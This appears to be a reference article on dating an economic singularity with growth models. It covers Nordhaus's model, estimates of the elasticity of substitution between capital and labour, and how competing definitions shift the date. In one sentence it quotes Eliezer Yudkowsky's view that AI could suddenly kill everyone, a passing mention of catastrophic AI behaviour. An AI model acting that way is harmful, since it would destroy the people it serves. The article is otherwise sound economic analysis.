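# When economic growth models date a technological singularity

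## What an economic singularity is and how it can be dated

An economic singularity is a point after which economic growth accelerates sharply because machines do more and more of the work of production, and better machines keep arriving without extra human labour. It adapts the older idea of a technological singularity, in which machine intelligence will one day improve so fast that people can no longer follow or predict what happens. The economic version concerns output rather than what machines can do. Because statistical agencies measure output, economists can model the singularity and estimate when it would happen. Their estimates range from a few years to a century or more, and some models give no date.

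The term "singularity" goes back to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the mathematician Irving Good proposed a mechanism, which he called an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The economist William Nordhaus (2015) retells this history in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* and notes that the computer scientists' discussion has no explicit economics. Computing can become almost free without much effect on total output, because people cannot eat electronic output and most production still needs labour, energy and materials.

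### The economic terms

A production function is a formula that gives output from inputs. In the simplest case, output Y depends on capital K (machines, buildings, software) and labour L, written Y = F(K, L). *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), a survey of the models in this field, makes the usual assumption in growth models that doubling both inputs doubles output.

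The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers. In developed countries it has long been about one third. In a competitive economy, it also measures how strongly output responds to capital. With a share of one third, 3% more capital yields about 1% more output. Suppose capital grows 3% a year and labour 1%. Capital then adds 1% to output and labour adds two thirds of 1%, about 1.7% together. If output grows 3%, the remaining 1.3% is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the growth that measured capital and labour do not explain. It is usually attributed to better technology. Nordhaus reports that TFP growth in American private business also averaged 1.3% a year between 1949 and 2014.

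The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input or good replaces another when relative prices change. If it is 1.25 and computers become 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 1.25% more computers relative to labour, so relative spending on computers rises slightly. If it is 0.5, they use only 0.5% more and relative spending falls. Economists call two things substitutes when the elasticity is above one and complements when it is below one. Trammell and Korinek give factory-made and handmade goods as an example of substitutes. When factories made their goods plentiful, people spent a larger share of their incomes on them. Their example of complements is left and right shoes, which are an extreme case because extra left shoes are worth nothing to someone who is short of right shoes.

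If computers are substitutes for labour, firms spend a growing share of their input budgets on computing as it gets cheaper, and the economy's growth rate approaches that of its fastest-improving input. If they are complements, computing's share shrinks as it gets cheaper, and labour limits growth. In a later version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at one at most, where values below one mean the two are complements. AI would therefore have to raise the elasticity above one to produce this kind of singularity.

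Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI and a leading economist, missed this possibility. In *The Shape of Automation* (1965), he expected computers to be able to do anything a person can do, and within his own time, yet he foresaw a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated" rise in productivity. He reasoned that a new technology lowers the amount of capital or labour needed per unit of output. Firms that use it make a profit, compete for inputs and bid up wages or interest rates until the profit is gone. Interest rates hardly move, because the supply of capital responds readily to them. Simon also took capital's share of income to be nearly constant, and concluded that almost all of the gain would go to workers. Nordhaus argues that Simon's mistake was to treat this share as constant. If machines really can duplicate workers, income shifts towards capital, and productivity would probably accelerate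 a great deal. Both economists start from the same assumption about machines, and whether growth stays normal or becomes explosive depends mostly on what happens to capital's share.

### Four kinds of faster growth

Output per person in the developed world has grown by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. A claim that AI will raise growth can mean any of four departures from that path.

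The mildest change is a one-time rise in the level of output, after which growth returns to normal. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which compares published AI scenarios, includes one in which output gains an extra 7% over ten years, or 0.68% a year, and growth returns to its old trend from 2036. A bigger change is a higher but steady growth rate, like the one the Industrial Revolution brought. A still bigger change is a growth rate that keeps rising without limit. The most extreme is a growth rate that rises so fast that output becomes infinite at a finite date.

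The table gives invented examples. Each economy starts with an output of 100, and growth compounds continuously.

| What happens | Growth per year | Output in year 20 | Year 40 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2% throughout | 149 | 223 | 272 |
| One-time rise in level | 2%, plus an extra 7% of output gained over the first ten years | 160 | 238 | 291 |
| Higher steady growth | 5% throughout | 272 | 739 | 1,218 |
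| Growth rate that keeps rising | 2% at first, doubling every ten years | 238 | 7,580 | 767,000 |
| Infinite output at a finite date | 2% at first, rising in proportion to output | 167 | 500 | infinite |

In the last row, the growth rate doubles whenever output doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on. These intervals sum to 50 years, so output becomes infinite in year 50. Yet in year 20 this economy is well behind the one with steady 5% growth, and even in year 40 it is far smaller than the one whose growth rate doubles every decade. Twenty years of data would therefore be a poor guide to which path an economy was on.

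Trammell and Korinek call an ever-rising growth rate a "Type I growth explosion" and infinite output in finite time a "Type II". As they say, physics rules out Type II, and it also rules out endless exponential growth. They take the equations to describe an economy until land, energy or some other limit constrains growth. The date when output would become infinite is therefore the latest date at which the model could still apply, and something must slow growth before then.

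### Why the definition changes the date

If output in a model becomes infinite at a finite time, that time is the date of the singularity. On any other path, the date depends on a chosen threshold for growth, and researchers choose different ones. Nordhaus dates the singularity to when growth crosses 20% a year. The researcher Tom Davidson uses a threshold of 30% a year for world output and calls this "explosive growth". *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) compares this with growth of about 3% a year since 1900. The world economy would double every two or three years at 30%, instead of every 20 to 30 years at 3%.

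Other definitions add conditions. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, also set the threshold at 30%, but they require world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which rules out recoveries from disasters. If a war cut output from 100 to 60 and peace brought it back to 100 the next year, output would grow 67% that year but only return to its pre-war level. The definition in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in Asterisk between Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy, requires the faster growth to last at least a decade. Clancy's illustration, quoted in AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction*, shows how demanding this is. Ten years of growth at 20% would bring about as much progress as 90 years at the usual 2%, enough to go from covered wagons to rocket ships.

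The choice can move a date by many years without any change in the forecast. The economy in the table whose growth rate doubles every ten years passes 10% in year 23, 20% in year 33 and 30% in year 39, and under the ten-year condition explosive growth could not be confirmed until year 49. Sometimes the choice determines whether there is a date at all. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* also has a scenario in which growth rises linearly from about 2% to 18% between 2026 and 2045. That economy crosses 10% around 2035 but has not reached Nordhaus's threshold when the scenario ends.

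Growth rates are also hard to judge by feel. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) doubt that AI will bring such growth within 10 to 15 years. They advise people to think first about levels, meaning how much richer the economy will be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year, though it sounds bold. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6% a year, and the same rate kept up for 30 years makes the economy a hundred times as rich. The yearly growth factor is the fifteenth root of the total increase: 2^(1/15) is 1.047 and 10^(1/15) is 1.166.

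Those are averages, and the path of growth also matters. Moll and Imas point out that if growth stays low at first, it has to be higher later to reach the same level. If growth is 2% a year for the first five years, doubling by year 15 takes about 6.1% a year over the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise takes nearly 25%. So two economies could both be ten times as rich in 15 years, but only the one that accelerated late would have had a singularity by Nordhaus's definition.

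### Definitions by capability

Much of the recent talk of a singularity doesn't refer to a growth rate. On 17 October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings in Bangkok that the singularity was here. The text of his lecture, in *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026), defines it as AI raising the pace of scientific and technical progress so much that people find it hard to keep up. He cites AI systems that contributed core insights to long-open mathematical problems, AI-designed viruses and drug candidates, and Anthropic's researchers, who now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. This evidence fits his definition, but it is about research and software and doesn't show how much of the gain reaches the rest of the economy.

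Clark mentioned an economic figure, a US economy of $44 trillion by 2030. According to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, it comes from the most extreme of three scenarios by Anthropic's economists and is not a prediction. In that scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge work and growth reaches 15% a year. Asianet Newsable puts current US output at $30.77 trillion, so reaching $44 trillion in four years would require average growth of a little under 10% a year. The singularity therefore began in 2026 by Clark's definition, but it would still not have come in 2030 by Nordhaus's, even if Anthropic's extreme scenario came true.

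Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have, like Clark, announced the singularity, and that the founders of the payments company Stripe dated it to 1 January 2026, while calling the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Stripe at least has commercial evidence, since the number of companies incorporating through its service more than doubled. But new companies are a small part of an economy, and their number can jump while the economy as a whole grows at an ordinary rate.

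The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in July 2026 that none of the executives had defined what they meant. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tests several definitions, including technology beyond human control, the merging of people with machines and Good's ultraintelligent machine, and finds that none has been met. Clark's lecture, three months later, does include a definition, but "hard to keep up" has no numerical threshold, so two people looking at the same research results could reasonably disagree about whether it applies.

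AI capabilities can also grow explosively without explosive economic growth. Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but still regard economic growth of 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes a much darker view from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that growth stays near 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. If he is right, output figures would not help anyone predict the event that matters most.

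### The steps to a date

For an economic singularity, then, a date depends on a series of choices and estimates. They come in this order:

1. Choose the event: whose output counts, how fast it must grow, and for how long.
2. Write a production function in which information capital (computers, software and related equipment) is an input separate from labour, and work out when growth would cross the chosen line. Nordhaus's model is the standard starting point.
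3. Estimate the elasticity of substitution, since the model accelerates only if it is above one.
4. Look in economic data for the signs that the model implies, such as a rising capital share, and extend any trend to the point where growth would cross the line.
5. Allow for tasks that are hard to automate and that production cannot do without, which push the date back.
6. Allow for AI that does research. Better technology can then speed up the search for still better technology and bring the date forward, unless new ideas become harder to find at the same pace.
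7. Allow for the time it takes to build chips, power stations and factories, and for firms to change how they work.
8. Compare the result with what forecasters expect, and with what investors do with their money.

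## Nordhaus's growth model and the date it gives

William Nordhaus, who died on 30 October 2026, was an economist at Yale and shared the 2018 Nobel prize for bringing climate change into the theory of long-run growth. His model of the singularity is textbook growth theory with one change. Technology raises the productivity of machines, at a constant and rapid rate, rather than that of workers, which stays the same. This makes growth accelerate without limit, provided that machines can replace workers easily enough.

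### The model

The model's economy uses two inputs, information capital and labour, to make a single good, which people either consume or invest. Nordhaus counted everything other than information capital as labour, including buildings, vehicles and raw materials. This affects the date because it lowers capital's initial share of income.

Output is Y = F(AK, L), where K is the quantity of capital, A is its efficiency and L is labour. The product AK is effective capital, so a computer that becomes twice as fast counts as two. Efficiency improves at a constant rate h and labour grows at a constant rate n. People save a constant fraction s of output and turn it into new capital, which never wears out, so the capital stock grows at the rate sY/K.

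Weighting the growth of each input by its share of income, with α for capital's share, gives the growth equation:

growth of Y = α(h + sY/K) + (1 − α)n

Suppose that capital's share of income, α, is 35%, capital's efficiency improves by 10% a year, the capital stock grows by 3% and labour stays constant. Effective capital then grows by 13% and output by 0.35 × 13%, or 4.55%. This is only growth accounting. The singularity arises because α can change over time, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, determines whether it rises or falls.

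If σ is below one, capital's share shrinks towards zero as effective capital becomes plentiful. The first term of the equation then disappears, and output grows at the rate n, no faster than labour. Growth per person falls towards zero even though the machines keep improving by 10% a year. This result depends on the assumption that workers never improve, so it is not a forecast of stagnation. Trammell and Korinek point out that the developed world has grown by raising the productivity of labour, because labour was the scarce input.

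If σ is exactly one (the Cobb-Douglas case), α stays constant, and capital and output eventually grow at the same steady rate, g. Substituting g for both growth rates in the equation gives g = α(h + g) + (1 − α)n, so g = n + αh/(1 − α). With a capital share of one third, improvement of 10% a year and constant labour, g is 5% a year.

If σ is above one, capital's share rises towards one and labour gradually stops mattering. Output becomes proportional to effective capital, Y = cAK, where c is a constant. Output per unit of capital, Y/K = cA, then rises at the rate h. The capital stock grows at sY/K, so its growth rate rises at the rate h as well. From some late date T onwards:

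growth of Y = h + s(Y_T/K_T)e^(h(t − T))

With h at 10%, the second term doubles about every seven years, so the growth rate rises without limit. Output is still finite on every date, which makes this the milder of Trammell and Korinek's two growth explosions. Nordhaus describes information capital as producing information that produces more information capital, faster every year.

Growth accelerates only if the elasticity is above one and improvement continues. Trammell and Korinek show why with the extreme case in which a machine can do everything a worker can. Efficiency is then the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If that number is constant, the machines multiply at a steady, perhaps very high, rate. If it rises, growth accelerates, and the machines might double in the first year and triple in the second.

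Nordhaus also considered whether consumers could bring about a singularity by spending more and more on information goods as these got cheaper. An appendix to the 2017 revision of his paper gives the example of computers, which had been getting about 10% a year cheaper relative to other consumption. At an elasticity of 1.25, their share of consumer spending would have risen from 2% to 2.6% in ten years, which is almost exactly what happened. But if such a shift went on forever, growth in consumption would level off at the growth rate of the information sector. Growth can accelerate without limit only if people can reinvest output as ever better capital, which they can't do with consumer goods.

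### The simulation

Nordhaus ran the model with numbers to check that the result was neither a mistake nor confined to "distant millennia". He held labour constant, let capital improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth went "off the charts" after about 70 years; the chart's scale ends at 200% a year.

An improvement of 10% a year is modest for computing, where the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. In Nordhaus's appendix, computer equipment was getting cheaper at close to 10% a year, but it would be extraordinary for all of an economy's capital to improve that fast.

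Wages in the simulation also soar. By year 80 they are growing by 200% a year, although labour's share of income is falling towards zero. Both can happen because labour's share shrinks more slowly than output grows. Nordhaus compared labour's part to crumbs from ever-larger mountains of cake. In the standard constant-elasticity production function, with a fixed amount of labour, wages rise in proportion to Y^(1/σ), where Y is output and σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. At an elasticity of 1.25 that is Y^0.8, so when output has grown 32-fold, wages have grown 16-fold and labour's share has halved.

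This good news for workers is less certain than the acceleration, because it depends on people keeping some advantage over machines, however slight. If machines can replace workers perfectly, more capital does nothing for wages. Nordhaus considered a case where this is true only of unskilled workers. Their pay would fall along with the price of machines, while skilled workers grew rich. He recalled the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once and were in great demand until calculating machines arrived. Nordhaus thought the reverse was also possible. Computers might take over the skilled jobs first, leaving everyone as unskilled assistants to the machines, with much more equal pay.

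Trammell and Korinek add a case in which better machines lower wages for everyone. They imagine one sector that uses only robots and another in which people work with equipment. When robots improve, investors move capital into the robot sector, so people have less equipment to work with and earn less. If a third of income in the human sector goes to the owners of equipment, wages fall unless technology there improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

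The assumption of a constant saving rate matters less than one might expect. The return on a unit of capital is αY/K, which rises without limit because α tends to one while Y/K keeps rising. The 2017 revision says instead that interest rates fall to zero as growth accelerates, which contradicts the equations. In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, the interest rate also rises with the efficiency of machines. High returns could make people save less, but Trammell and Korinek show that saving can't fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration unless people become ever less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer.

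The simulation has probably not changed since the working papers. The 2017 revision gives a spreadsheet named model_060314.xlsx as the source of its chart, and the replication files for the 2021 article, *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), include a spreadsheet of the same name that Nordhaus last modified in October 2016. The wording of the conclusion changed slightly. The 2017 abstract says the tests suggest the singularity is not near. The published introduction, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, calls this conclusion "tentative" and adds that the tests can give early warning.

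### What moves the date

Seventy years is the result for one set of numbers. A short formula shows how much it depends on them. With a constant elasticity, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share is

α/(1 − α) = constant × (AK/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

so this ratio grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of effective capital per worker. At an elasticity of 1.25 the multiplier is 0.2, and if effective capital per worker grows by 13% a year, the ratio grows by 2.6%.

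Nordhaus found that growth in his simulation passed 20% a year, his threshold for the singularity, at about the time capital's share of income passed 80%. The time until the singularity can therefore be estimated from how long capital's share takes to rise from 35%, roughly its present level, to 80%. The ratio of capital's share to labor's has to rise from 0.35/0.65 to 0.80/0.20, a factor of 7.4. At 2.6% a year, compounded continuously, that takes 77 years.

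The figures in the table are this reference's own calculations, not Nordhaus's. The second and third columns apply the formula, assuming effective capital per worker grows by a steady 13% a year. The last two columns come from running the whole model with constant labour, 10% yearly improvement, an initial capital share of 35% and a capital stock that grows by 3% a year at first. The figures in these two columns are accurate to about a year.

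| Elasticity | Years from a 35% to an 80% capital share, steady 13% | Years from 4% to 80%, steady 13% | Years from 35% to 80%, whole model | Years until growth passes 20%, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 170 | 386 | 112 | 97 |
| 1.25 | 77 | 176 | 59 | 57 |
| 1.5 | 46 | 105 | 38 | 41 |
| 2 | 31 | 70 | 27 | 33 |

Growth is faster in the whole model because capital accumulation speeds up. As output grows relative to the capital stock, the same saving rate adds proportionally more capital each year. At an elasticity of 1.25, the capital stock grows by 3% a year at first, by about 6% in year 30 and by 18% in year 60. Nordhaus's run must have started from somewhat different values, because its wages were growing by 200% a year in year 80, while wages under the values used here would be growing by only about 50%. His description of the run doesn't include a saving rate or a starting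 capital share.

The date is most sensitive to the elasticity when the elasticity is close to one. Raising the elasticity from 1.1 to 1.25 brings the date of 20% growth forward by 40 years, while raising it from 1.5 to 2 brings that date forward by only eight. If the elasticity is exactly one, the singularity never happens. Most estimates for capital and labour are near one, some above and some below, so a small measurement error could change the result from a singularity within a lifetime to none at all.

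The capital share is also only a rough guide to the date, because the timing depends on the elasticity, which is hard to measure. Growth passes 20% about 15 years before capital's share reaches 80% if the elasticity is 1.1, but about six years after if it is 2.

Nordhaus noted that slower improvement in capital delays the changes in the model. If capital improves by 5% a year instead of 10%, and the capital stock initially grows by 1.5% instead of 3%, every rate halves, so every change takes twice as long. At an elasticity of 1.25, capital's share then reaches 80% after about 117 years instead of 59, and growth at that point is only about 11%, well short of a singularity.

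One reason to distrust the 35% runs altogether is that they treat all capital as if it improved like computers. As a result, their economy grows by 4.55% a year from the start, well above the roughly 2% a year at which output per person has actually grown. With an elasticity of 1.25, output has risen about 360-fold and wages about 110-fold by the time capital's share reaches 80%. With an elasticity of 2, output would need to rise only about 11-fold for capital to reach the same share.

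The 4% column fits Nordhaus's description of the model better, because that description counts only information capital as capital. The 4% is illustrative. His tables give shares of the capital stock, not of income. In 2012, information-processing equipment made up 3.7% of private fixed assets in America and software made up 1.6%. If every dollar of capital earned the same return and capital as a whole earned a third of income, the two together would earn a little under 2% of income. But computers wear out fast and have to earn more per dollar than buildings do, so their actual share of income is probably higher. Starting from 2% instead of 4% would add about 27 years at an elasticity of 1.25.

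From a 4% start, the full model takes close to 170 years at an elasticity of 1.25, only slightly less than the formula's 176. Information capital initially adds only about half a percentage point to growth (4% of 13%), so output grows more slowly than the capital stock, and accumulation slows for roughly the first 50 years before speeding up. With the elasticity and the rate of improvement unchanged, the choice of what to count as capital moves the date by more than a century.

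### What the model leaves out

The model has no separate tasks. It represents everything that machines can and can't do with one constant, the elasticity. In reality, machines take over particular jobs while new jobs appear. Nordhaus discussed this process but didn't include it in his equations. He described a race between automation and the invention of new tasks, in which there would be a new list of tasks by the time AI had mastered those of 2016. He thought superintelligent machines would win the race because they would also take over the work of automating tasks, but he called this highly speculative.

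An elasticity that has been constant may also change suddenly. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which firms could build robots that do everything a worker does, but don't because the robots cost too much. Until firms build them, the economy has an elasticity of exactly one and a constant capital share. Technology raises wages while the cost of a robot stays the same. Robots become worth building once capital per worker exceeds α/(1 − α) times the cost of a robot that replaces one worker, where α is the capital share. If the capital share is one third and the robot costs $1 million, firms begin to build it when capital per worker passes $500,000. From then on, people and robots are perfect substitutes at the margin, and growth accelerates. There would be no sign of this in past data, and a date extrapolated from a slowly rising capital share would be too late.

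The model has no automated research either. Capital improves by 10% a year regardless of how much output there is or how many machines could help design better ones. Letting output and machines speed up this improvement could make the date earlier, but through a different mechanism from Nordhaus's, which relies entirely on machines replacing workers in production.

Finally, the model includes no resource that can run out. Nordhaus considered the objection that a singularity would break the laws of nature, since every process needs energy and many need scarce materials or clean water. He replied that the amount of a resource needed for each unit of output can fall, in theory as fast as output rises. He cited computing as evidence. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, needed about 55 watts for each operation per second, while a desktop computer of the 2010s used about 75 watts to carry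 out 10 trillion operations per second. Nordhaus estimated that energy per operation had fallen by a factor of about 10 trillion, though his rounded figures give roughly 7 trillion.

The example is striking, but it comes from computing, the industry where such examples are easiest to find. Computing handles information, whose physical form can shrink almost to nothing, unlike a house or a meal. Growth of 20% a year would have to include much besides computation. Nordhaus admitted that the physical questions were too deep for his study to treat properly, so his reply is best taken as a reason not to dismiss the model on physical grounds.

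Trammell and Korinek add a natural resource to the equations. They assume a fixed supply of land, or of anything else that nobody can make more of, which earns a constant share of income. Growth then no longer accelerates forever. Once machines can do all the work, it settles at the growth rate of total factor productivity divided by the resource's share. They put the share of natural resources today below 5% and see no clear rise in it. With productivity growth of 1.3% a year, the American average since 1949, a share of 5% gives steady growth of 26% a year. That is above Nordhaus's threshold, so a fixed resource could prevent growth from accelerating forever and still permit a singularity as he defined it. With a share of 10%, growth settles at only 13% and never reaches the threshold. If the resource is a complement to everything else, so that its share rises as it becomes scarcer, it eventually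 halts the acceleration completely. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this limit is close, since humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight.

The economist Robin Hanson, who had also modelled growth with machine intelligence, responded to the first version of Nordhaus's paper in a blog post called *Failed Singularity Model*. He noted that growth in the model accelerates "even though the rate of innovation never changes". The acceleration comes from reinvestment and from capital's rising share, so this is not an error, but the model leaves out the mechanism most people associate with a singularity, in which intelligent machines speed up invention.

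Hanson objected mainly that the model doesn't fit the facts. Nordhaus had derived six trends that should appear in economic data if a singularity were approaching, and for four of them the data were moving in the opposite direction. Hanson added that the best estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital were below one, in which case the model predicts no acceleration. Nordhaus judged the evidence on the elasticity ambiguous.

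Hanson took this as a failure of one model and left open whether a singularity was coming. He said many other models were possible, praised Nordhaus's as a good standard for later attempts, and asked readers for a simple, concrete model that fitted the data better. Trammell and Korinek's economy of unbuilt robots is a partial answer, and they credit Hanson's earlier work as an inspiration for it. Their model can match an elasticity of one and a steady capital share and still end in explosive growth, but getting a date from it would require knowing what a robot that can replace any worker will cost.

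## Measuring how easily computers replace other inputs

Nordhaus's model reaches a singularity only if the elasticity of substitution is above one. Economists have estimated the elasticity between capital and labour since the early 1960s, mostly for purposes unrelated to AI, and the best recent evidence puts it below one for capital as a whole. Computers and software may be different, since the few direct estimates for them tend to be above one, but these estimates are fragile.

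### Inferring the elasticity from prices

Economists infer the elasticity of substitution from how much more capital per worker firms use when wages rise relative to the rental rate of capital, the cost of using a machine for a year.

The trouble is that technology changes at the same time as prices. A firm may buy more machines per worker because wages went up, or because a new technique needs more machines. In growth rates:

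growth of K/L = σ × growth of W/R + (σ − 1) × (growth of A − growth of B)

Here K/L is capital per worker, W/R is the wage relative to the rental rate, σ is the elasticity, and A and B are the efficiency of capital and of labour. Statistics give K/L and W/R but not σ or the gap between A and B, which leaves one equation with two unknowns. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez, and separately Sato, showed in the 1970s that such data can't determine both unknowns without a further assumption, as the economist Alwyn Young explains in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change* (2025).

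According to Young's figures for American private business, capital per worker grew by 1.7% a year between 1987 and 2021, wages grew by 0.9% a year relative to the rental rate, and total factor productivity grew by 0.58% a year. The table shows how efficiency must have changed under different elasticities, calculated from these rounded figures.

| Assumed elasticity | Growth in capital's efficiency, per year | Growth in workers' efficiency, per year |
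|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | −2.3% | 2.6% |
| 1.25 | 1.9% | −0.4% |
| 1.5 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

All four rows fit the data equally well. Young calculates that if neither machines nor workers became less efficient over the 34 years, the elasticity must be above 1.38, and above 1.72 for the years since 2004. Almost no published estimates are that high. Young suggests that the elasticity could still be low, because when automation spreads capital over more tasks, each task gets less of it, and this looks like a fall in capital's efficiency in the statistics.

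The third row, which uses the elasticity of 1.25 from Nordhaus's simulation, also matters for the date. With that elasticity, these data imply that effective capital grew only about 4% a year faster than effective labour. At that rate, capital's share of income would take about 250 years to rise from 35% to 80%, compared with 77 years if the gap were 13%.

### Capital as a whole

Nordhaus reviewed the literature in his 2017 revision and found no consistent estimate. Kenneth Arrow and colleagues, who introduced the standard formula in 1961, mostly found elasticities below one. Ernst Berndt estimated about 1.2 in 1976, and Robert Chirinko favoured a value below one in a 2008 survey. Nordhaus's own regressions on American business from 1948 to 2014 gave 1.08 if he assumed that technology favoured neither capital nor labour, and 0.66 if he allowed it to favour one of them steadily over time.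 When he also corrected for errors that persist from year to year, neither estimate was reliably different from one. He concluded that the data show little, if anything, about this parameter.

Later evidence points to a lower elasticity. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, which would be close enough to one to keep Nordhaus's question open. But the less precise estimates tended to be larger, a typical sign of publication bias. Imprecise estimates vary widely, and researchers are more likely to discard a very low one than a high one because a negative elasticity makes no sense. Correcting for this alone gives about 0.5, according to Young. The average falls to 0.3 when Gechert and colleagues also correct for two methods that raise the estimates: comparing countries with each other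 and leaving out the equation for firms' demand for capital.

A second collection, by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, covers 2,419 estimates for the United States. Young reports its plausible range as 0.45 to 0.87. His own estimate, from 61 American industries, is around 0.5. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites an earlier draft and gives 0.4 to 0.5. To address the problem of two unknowns, Young assumes that the random shocks to the efficiency of capital, labour and bought-in materials are unrelated. He calls this assumption "heroic", but his main results barely change when he relaxes it near his estimates.

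Estimating the elasticity still requires an assumption, but methods with quite different assumptions mostly give estimates below one. Studies that start from individual American factories give 0.5 to 0.7. With an elasticity in that range, Nordhaus's model gives no date for a singularity.

### Where the estimate of 1.25 comes from

The best-known estimate above one comes from *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2013). Since the early 1980s, labour's share of income had fallen in most countries, while investment goods, especially computers, had become cheaper. Cheaper capital can explain the fall in labour's share if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, is above one, because a 1% fall in the rental rate raises capital's share by (σ − 1)%. From differences between countries' trends, Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated an elasticity of about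 1.25 and attributed roughly half of the fall in labour's share to cheaper capital. At that elasticity, a 10% fall in the rental rate would raise capital's share from 35% to about 36%.

Few countries publish rental rates, so some researchers have used the purchase price of investment goods instead. Glover and Short (2019), in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?*, object that the rental rate and the purchase price move together only after prices have been stable for a long time. When machines get cheaper, a country invests more and its consumption climbs for years. Interest rates stay up during those years, so the rental rate falls more slowly than the purchase price. If the data begin late in this process, they show a flat price and a labour share that is still falling. A researcher who looks only at the price will attribute a large effect to a tiny price change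 and overestimate the elasticity.

Glover and Short add consumption growth to the calculation, and their average estimate is 0.97, not reliably different from one. This weakens the case for 1.25 considerably but doesn't explain the whole gap. In their theory, leaving out consumption growth exaggerates an estimate's distance from one in either direction. The omission can turn 1.01 into a much larger number, but it can't move an estimate from below one to above it. Some of the gap must therefore have another source, probably the choice of countries and statistical methods.

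### Computers and software

The elasticity of substitution that matters most for a singularity is the one between labour and information capital. There are far fewer estimates of it than of the elasticity between labour and capital as a whole, which includes warehouses and lorries.

Nordhaus made a rough calculation for each type of capital by comparing the change in its share of the capital stock with the change in its relative price. Over 1929–2015, this gives an elasticity of about 1.6 for information-processing equipment and about 3.5 for intellectual property such as software and research. In the latest period, 2000–2015, the figures fell to 0.7 and 1.3. The method attributes every change in share to price, so anything else that increased firms' demand for computers raises the estimates. The estimates also measure how easily computers replace other capital, so they are weak evidence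 of how easily computers replace workers.

Jerbashian (2024), in *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital*, estimates how easily capital substitutes for labour, using data on nine European countries from 1996 to 2020. He finds an elasticity of 1.19 between labour and a bundle of information technology and intellectual property, and 0.75 between labour and traditional capital. This would explain why capital as a whole can look like a complement to labour even though computers and software are substitutes for it.

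An elasticity of substitution of 1.19 is high enough to produce a singularity, but only slowly. If information capital starts with 4% of income and effective capital per worker grows by 13% a year, its share takes about 220 years to reach 80%, compared with 176 years at an elasticity of 1.25.

The 1.19 estimate warrants caution. It depends on how capital is grouped, and the elasticity becomes 1.58 if information capital is set against labour and traditional capital together. The American figure is 1.71, but it rests on 24 yearly observations, and Jerbashian says that it is sensitive to the starting values of the computation. The European estimates also imply that the efficiency of information technology doubled every year, on top of the improvement already in the official figures, while the efficiency of intellectual property fell by about 10% a year. Both rates are hard to believe, and Jerbashian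 admits that his negative rates are hard to explain within the standard theory.

Computers' share of income gives a simpler check. If computers were good substitutes for everything else, this share should have risen sharply as their price plummeted. Jones and Tonetti find that it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. They take this as a sign that the elasticity of substitution is below one. Charles Jones's lecture *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) shows the same series staying between 3% and 4.5% since the mid-1980s.

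Some of the income may have moved from hardware to software. In Jerbashian's American data, information technology's share of income fell from 2.9% to 1.3% between 1997 and 2020, while intellectual property's share rose from 6.6% to 8.6%. Their combined share barely changed, from 9.5% to 9.9%, which suggests an elasticity close to one. Even this small rise is hard to interpret, because intellectual property also includes research that has nothing to do with computers.

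Software is about 2% of the American economy, and Jones concludes from this that an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer. That is almost exactly right if the elasticity is 0.5. At 0.87, the top of the plausible range for the United States, the gain would be about 14%, and at any elasticity above one it would be infinite.

### Substitution in consumption

Consumers also substitute between goods and services. In the 1960s, William Baumol and William Bowen studied the performing arts and observed that a concert still takes as many musicians as it ever did, while the rest of the economy becomes more productive. Musicians' pay has to keep up with other wages, so concerts become more expensive relative to other goods. If people keep buying them, a growing share of spending goes to activities whose productivity hardly improves, and overall growth slows. This is called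 the Baumol effect, or "cost disease".

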